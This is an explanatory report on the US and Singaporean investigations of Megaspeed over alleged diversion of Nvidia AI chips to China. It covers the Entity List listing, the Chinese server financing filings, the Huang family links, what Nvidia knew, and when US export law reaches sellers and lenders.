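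In an unrelated case, Chinese regulators found that Kang's firm, Hexi Investment, had failed to disclose a shareholding. According to the newsletter CTB with Zhou Zhou, Hexi raised more than 1.8 billion yuan between November 2014 and August 2015 and traded shares in a listed company, Huizhou Technology, through several accounts. Holdings above 5% must be disclosed, and the securities regulator found that the accounts together exceeded that level from 20 January to 20 May 2015, reaching 8.3% on 30 March. The newsletter also says that regulators held Kang responsible in 2026 for related-party transactions that were not reviewed and disclosed as required. Reuters could not reach Kang for comment on its report.

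The Huizhou case shows that Kang's firm once held a large stake that investors couldn't see. It isn't evidence that he or Alice Huang had a hidden stake in Century Litong or Wuhu Century Longteng a decade later, and no published record shows one.

Hidden influence is also less plausible at Century Litong than at the Wuhu company. Lettall backed Century Litong's leases with a sum close to its own entire net worth and reports the company's debts in its own accounts, so it had strong reason to keep control. The Wuhu company changed hands recently, and its new owner is still not named in the published accounts, so a lasting family role there is much harder to rule out.

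### Did Alice Huang take part in any of the deals?

None of the published accounts shows Alice Huang negotiating, signing or guaranteeing any of the leases or the pledge. Some coverage could suggest otherwise, such as Moon (2026), *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, which describes a smuggling network "with Alice Huang at the center". But EconoTimes points out that the Bloomberg report did not say whether she took part in acquiring the Dell servers it traced to Shanghai. She may well connect all these companies without having arranged any particular purchase. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

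Reuters could not reach Alice Huang or Huang Yu, and The New York Times describes Alice Huang's whereabouts as unknown. Century Litong, Century Huatong and Lettall did not respond to Reuters. Neither Lettall nor Century Huatong appears to have made a public statement about the family links since the report came out on 25 November.

A week earlier, on 18 November, Lettall had written on an investor question-and-answer platform that it had obtained all its computing resources through lawful and compliant commercial channels, Yicai reported. The post came five days after Bloomberg's report on the Dell servers. Lettall did not mention Alice Huang, its suppliers or any chip model. Century Litong's purchases could have been lawful and compliant under Chinese law even if someone further up the supply chain had broken US export rules.

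## The US investigation and how the listings fit it

The US investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Alice Huang formerly controlled. US officials have not publicly accused any of the Chinese companies in the Reuters report of breaking export rules. Their only published account of the investigation is a short joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, dated 16 November. Some press reports date it to 17 November because the Department of Justice posted it online that morning.

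### What officials have disclosed about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, which is meant to confirm that exported goods are in the declared location and are being used as declared. They also interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

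The investigators needed records of indirect sales because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which build them into machines they sell to data centres. Nvidia's invoices might therefore show only the server maker as the buyer.

The departments did not disclose what the inspectors found or which premises they visited. The presence of Singaporean officials suggests the check took place in Singapore. Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so a visit to Singapore alone could not have accounted for all its hardware. The statement does not mention the Shanghai data centre, Century Litong or Wuhu Century Longteng.

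It does, however, call Alice Huang Megaspeed's chief executive at the time of the interview. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that she was a director and the managing director only from March to November 2023. If US officials have her title right, she was running the company 19 months after her name left Singapore's register, and was probably in charge throughout 2024, when Century Litong signed its five leases. Megaspeed did not answer The Straits Times' question about what role she held before she left.

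How the case passed to the Justice Department is in dispute. A week before the joint statement, The New York Times reported that the Commerce investigation had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". In the joint statement, the two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not identify the reports.

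If the investigation did lose months in 2025, the lack of charges so far is weaker evidence that Megaspeed did nothing wrong. Public Trust Tracker found no public charges or court filings in the case as of 1 December 2026. On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed and other companies over concerns that they had funnelled Nvidia's best chips into China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*).

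According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Blanche said that brokers, many of whom the department has charged, had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. These cases make diversion through middlemen a realistic explanation for restricted chips in Shanghai, but they are not evidence about Megaspeed in particular.

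Prosecutors may also be investigating Alice Huang. Signorile (2026), in *Trump sent his lapdog Blanche onto TV to defend Nvidia*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, reports that hours after Blanche's interviews, CBS revealed that the Justice Department was investigating her. Reuters and other news organisations have been unable to reach her for comment.

### The Entity List rule

On 23 November 2026, two days before the Reuters report, BIS filed a rule (Federal Register document 2026-23999) that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the names and countries in the rule, and Liang describes how the companies are connected.

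| Company | Country in the rule | Connection to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The company under investigation |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Parent company since November 2023 |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
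| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary |

"PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. PT Megaspeed International may therefore be the Indonesian subsidiary that appears in the import records, even though the rule places it in Malaysia.

Anyone who wants to supply these seven companies now needs a licence for every item that US export rules cover, including ordinary network equipment and spare parts as well as AI chips. BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve them. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing probably matters more to server makers and other suppliers. Liang reports that BIS also advises US companies to treat any dealings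 with a listed company as a warning sign.

BIS based the rule on a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that they had diverted any. According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register, the general standard for the list is "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from several departments decides, and it can act without warning the company or hearing its side first. The standard is lower than for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The companies' addition to the list therefore shows how officials judged the risk, but adds little to the public evidence about what Megaspeed did.

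Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights and reputation.

### Whether the listing reaches the Chinese companies

None of the Chinese companies in the Reuters filings is among the seven. The rule does not mention Century Litong, Wuhu Century Longteng, Century Huatong, Lettall or the Chinese lenders.

A listing can in principle apply to companies it does not name. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register in September 2025, extends the licence requirements to any company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, initially for one year, as part of a trade truce with China.

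Whether or not the rule is in force, it would not cover either of the two companies behind the 764 servers and modules, based on what is known about their ownership. The rule counts shares owned by listed parties. Lettall, which has owned all of Century Litong since mid-2024, is not on the list. Huang Yu, Alice Huang's sister, controlled Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles until early 2026, but the November listing names no individuals.

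For example, if Swiftdata owned 30% of the Wuhu company and Speedmatrix another 25%, their combined 55% would bring it under the Affiliates Rule. If Huang Yu owned all the shares herself, the rule would not apply, however closely she worked with her sister. Published accounts have not named Wuhu Century Longteng's current owner, so it could have a listed owner, but no known record points to one.

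BIS also listed Megaspeed only after Century Litong had signed its leases in 2024 and the Wuhu company had made its pledge in April 2026. Adding both companies to the list now would not make those deals violations of the listing, so any case about them would have to rest on the rules that applied to the chips at the time.

### How Megaspeed and Singapore have responded

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the company told Newsweek Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now. If that date is right, she left about two months after US and Singaporean officials interviewed her. Her departure also came after the 2024 leases but before the Wuhu pledge.

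On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said that it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance with export controls and make a full inventory of its graphics processors. Tan Yong Pong, its chairman and chief executive, signed the announcement. The inventory could help Megaspeed a lot if the lawyers compare the machines they find with everything the company bought, because a count of the machines now in its data centres would not reveal any that had left. Megaspeed did not respond when The Straits Times asked about its listing.

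Singapore began its own investigation of Megaspeed and Alice Huang in February 2025, over possible false declarations connected with server purchases. Its government has stressed that the investigation of Huang was not about espionage.

According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, and investigations continue. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" to get around US export controls, and that talks with American officials were continuing.

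The Singapore case could produce useful evidence for the American one. When a company buys restricted servers, it usually has to tell the seller where they will go and who will use them. A false answer would help show intent, because a buyer who plans to keep the servers at the declared site has little reason to lie. But a false answer could explain how the servers in the Chinese filings reached Shanghai only if it concerned those same servers.

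### The investigation and the financing on one timeline

| Date | Event | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | Alice Huang serves as Megaspeed's registered director | Megaspeed |
| 2024, month not given | The Commerce Department opens its investigation of Megaspeed | Investigation |
| May to December 2024 | Century Litong takes out five leases for up to 512 servers, which arrive between May and September | Financing |
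| February 2025 | Singapore begins investigating possible false declarations | Investigation |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for sales records | Investigation |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; officials make the end-use check and interview Alice Huang | Investigation |
| After the June 2025 check | The Justice Department takes the lead | Investigation |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, by the company's account | Megaspeed |
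| Early 2026 | Huang Yu's control of Wuhu Century Longteng ends | Financing |
| April 2026 | Wuhu Century Longteng pledges 252 modules to Ping An Bank | Financing |
| 16 November 2026 | The two departments issue their joint statement | Investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the Entity List rule | Investigation |
| 25 November 2026 | Reuters reports the Chinese filings | Financing |
| 6 December 2026 | Blanche says that the investigation of Megaspeed continues | Investigation |

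Reuters reports that businesses connected to Alice Huang's family and associates helped to finance and equip China's AI industry "even as" US authorities investigated Megaspeed. This is certainly true of the Wuhu pledge, which came about ten months after the end-use check, but it is less certain for the leases. All five leases came after the Commerce Department opened its investigation if it did so in January 2024, but only the December lease came after if the investigation opened in late November.

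No published evidence shows that Century Litong or its lenders knew about the investigation in 2024. If they did not know, signing a lease while American officials were investigating a company in Singapore would not suggest defiance or concealment.

The financing dates also do not show when the servers were imported. The April 2026 pledge is equally consistent with an import in early 2024, before the end-use check, and one in early 2026, after it.

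### Are the listed servers part of the Megaspeed case?

Reuters does not claim that the servers in the Chinese filings contain chips that Megaspeed diverted. For that to be true, the financing and the investigation would have to involve the same people, companies and machines, and someone would need to have moved the machines to China unlawfully.

Alice Huang's sister controlled the Wuhu company until shortly before its pledge, but the family's known interest in Century Litong was small and had disappeared by mid-2024. No published record shows Alice Huang arranging any of the deals.

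There is no comparable overlap in companies. The Chinese borrowers do not own Megaspeed, and Megaspeed is not known to own them. The Entity List rule gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed, but this is only its old name. The name recalls Century Huatong's stake in the former parent, but it is not evidence that the two groups shared equipment in 2024 or 2026.

The argument is weakest on the machines themselves, because no published record matches a server that Megaspeed bought with one in the Reuters filings. The Blackwell rack that Gigabyte sent to Malaysia comes closest to having a documented route from Southeast Asia to Shanghai, but its buyer is unnamed and it is probably not among the 764.

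The sums don't show whether Megaspeed supplied the Chinese equipment. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure that Liang cites. The later Reuters figure of $13.3 billion, which Stanciuc reports, covers hardware deals in Megaspeed's records and may include orders that never arrived. The $270 million in the Chinese filings is about 6% of the first amount and 2% of the second. Megaspeed was therefore large enough to have supplied all the Chinese equipment and still have kept most of its purchases in its own data centres, but so were many other buyers and resellers in the region.

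There is better evidence that some of the hardware, at least the Wuhu modules, reached China unlawfully. Those modules may be among the servers that The New York Times traced. The evidence for Century Litong's servers is much weaker, because they could be H800s imported lawfully in 2023.

Even proof of smuggling would not establish that Megaspeed was involved, because a reseller in Malaysia or Hong Kong could have sent restricted servers to Wuhu without the company's help. Prosecutors could also show that Megaspeed diverted chips to customers elsewhere in China, even if every server in the Century Litong leases was lawfully imported. The two cases support each other only if they involve the same machines.

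### What would count as a violation

US export rules still apply to a chip after a company in Singapore or Shanghai buys it. Most advanced Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan, but the rules cover them because their manufacture depends on American technology.

To establish a basic violation, the US government would have to identify the chip, show that moving it to that destination or user required a licence on the date of the shipment, and show that someone exported, re-exported or transferred it without one. The filings help identify a chip only when they include a serial number or a specific description, and they contain nothing about whether a licence was required or whether someone moved the chip without one.

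The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty on an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum is the larger of a fixed sum, about $375,000 in 2025, and twice the value of the transaction. For a shipment worth $57 million, the value of the servers in the AVIC deal, the maximum would be $114 million.

A criminal case is harder to prove because, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, prosecutors must show that a person broke the rules wilfully, which broadly means knowing the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. People who help or cause someone else to break the rules, or conspire to break them, can also be guilty. A middleman who tells an American supplier that servers will stay in Malaysia, while planning to send them to Shanghai, could therefore face charges even if another company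 ships them.

Century Litong's legal position would depend on what it knew, which the registry filings don't show. It ordered its servers through a supplier that Lettall calls "Company 6", and Lettall says it obtained all its computing resources lawfully. If the supplier smuggled H100s and told Century Litong that they were older H800 stock, Century Litong might have had no reason to suspect a violation. Its position would be far worse if it asked for newly imported H100s and discussed how to avoid a licence.

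### When financing a server can break US law

A lender can break US export rules without shipping anything. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to finance, buy, sell, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. The ban also covers leases and bank loans.

"Knowing" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately ignored known facts or avoided learning them. A bank therefore cannot protect itself by refusing to look at an invoice that it has good reason to think would reveal smuggled chips. In October 2024 BIS advised banks to check whether their customers appear on its lists and to watch for signs of evasion.

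The provision may matter more to the Chinese lenders than the ban on unlicensed in-country transfers. In a pledge or a finance lease, the company that raises the money normally uses the machines itself, so the financing alone probably wouldn't count as a transfer. But if a lender repossessed smuggled servers and sold them to another data centre, that sale could count as one.

If a leasing firm paid for servers in June 2024, an invoice for H100s delivered directly from a foreign supplier would be strong evidence against it. By then, H100 exports to China had needed a licence for almost two years, and BIS would ordinarily have refused one. Prosecutors would still have to show that the firm understood this. An invoice for H800s would be much weaker evidence, because the supplier might have imported them before the October 2023 rule.

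The vague wording in many filings does not resolve this. A lender might write "AI high-performance servers" to avoid recording a restricted chip, but such general descriptions are also routine in the registry. Prosecutors would need more specific evidence, such as a message from an employee asking to remove "Nvidia" from a draft.

They would also have to prove the original violation. If the servers entered China lawfully, paying for them did not break General Prohibition Ten, even if the lender suspected otherwise. Neither Reuters nor the two departments, in their joint statement, accused the lenders of breaking US law.

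### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia's legal position also depends largely on what it knew. In late 2025 the company told reporters that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. By then it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, as the joint statement later revealed. This doesn't contradict what it told reporters, since a supplier may stop selling to a customer as a precaution while officials investigate. But site visits can miss diverted servers unless the visitors have a complete list of what the customer bought and check the serial numbers against it.

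In a closed-door House interview on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). He said in his defence that Nvidia did not know. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is consistent with his earlier statement that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips, because other companies could have done the smuggling.

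The House committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript of the Nvidia CEO's answers, which runs to more than 250 pages, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia would not know the details of most sales, so his lack of knowledge is poor evidence of what Nvidia's sales and compliance staff knew.

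Documents may be more informative. A Republican senator has asked for the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, which could show what officials told the company about Megaspeed and when. A specific warning before June 2025 would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it had no reason to worry about its later shipments. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

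Blanche has gone further than Jensen Huang in clearing Nvidia. On 6 December he told ABC News that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence that Jensen Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime. He also said the department had investigations "going into" Nvidia because of "who they are and other companies that they deal with". He appears to have meant that prosecutors are seeking information about Nvidia's customers, since he called Nvidia a cooperative partner in export cases.

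His statement deserves some credence because Nvidia gave investigators documents, interviews and other data. But Nvidia was not a target of those investigations, and the department did not formally investigate Jensen Huang before his reinstatement, according to The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), a Reuters report citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Blanche relied on investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and that his conclusion could change as those investigations continued. His statement also doesn't clear Megaspeed, Alice Huang or anyone who handled the servers after Nvidia sold the chips.

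The compliance measures that Nvidia announced on 30 November do not show who first bought the servers listed in the Chinese filings. The Senate committee also wants to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department opened the Megaspeed investigation and made the June 2025 check. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
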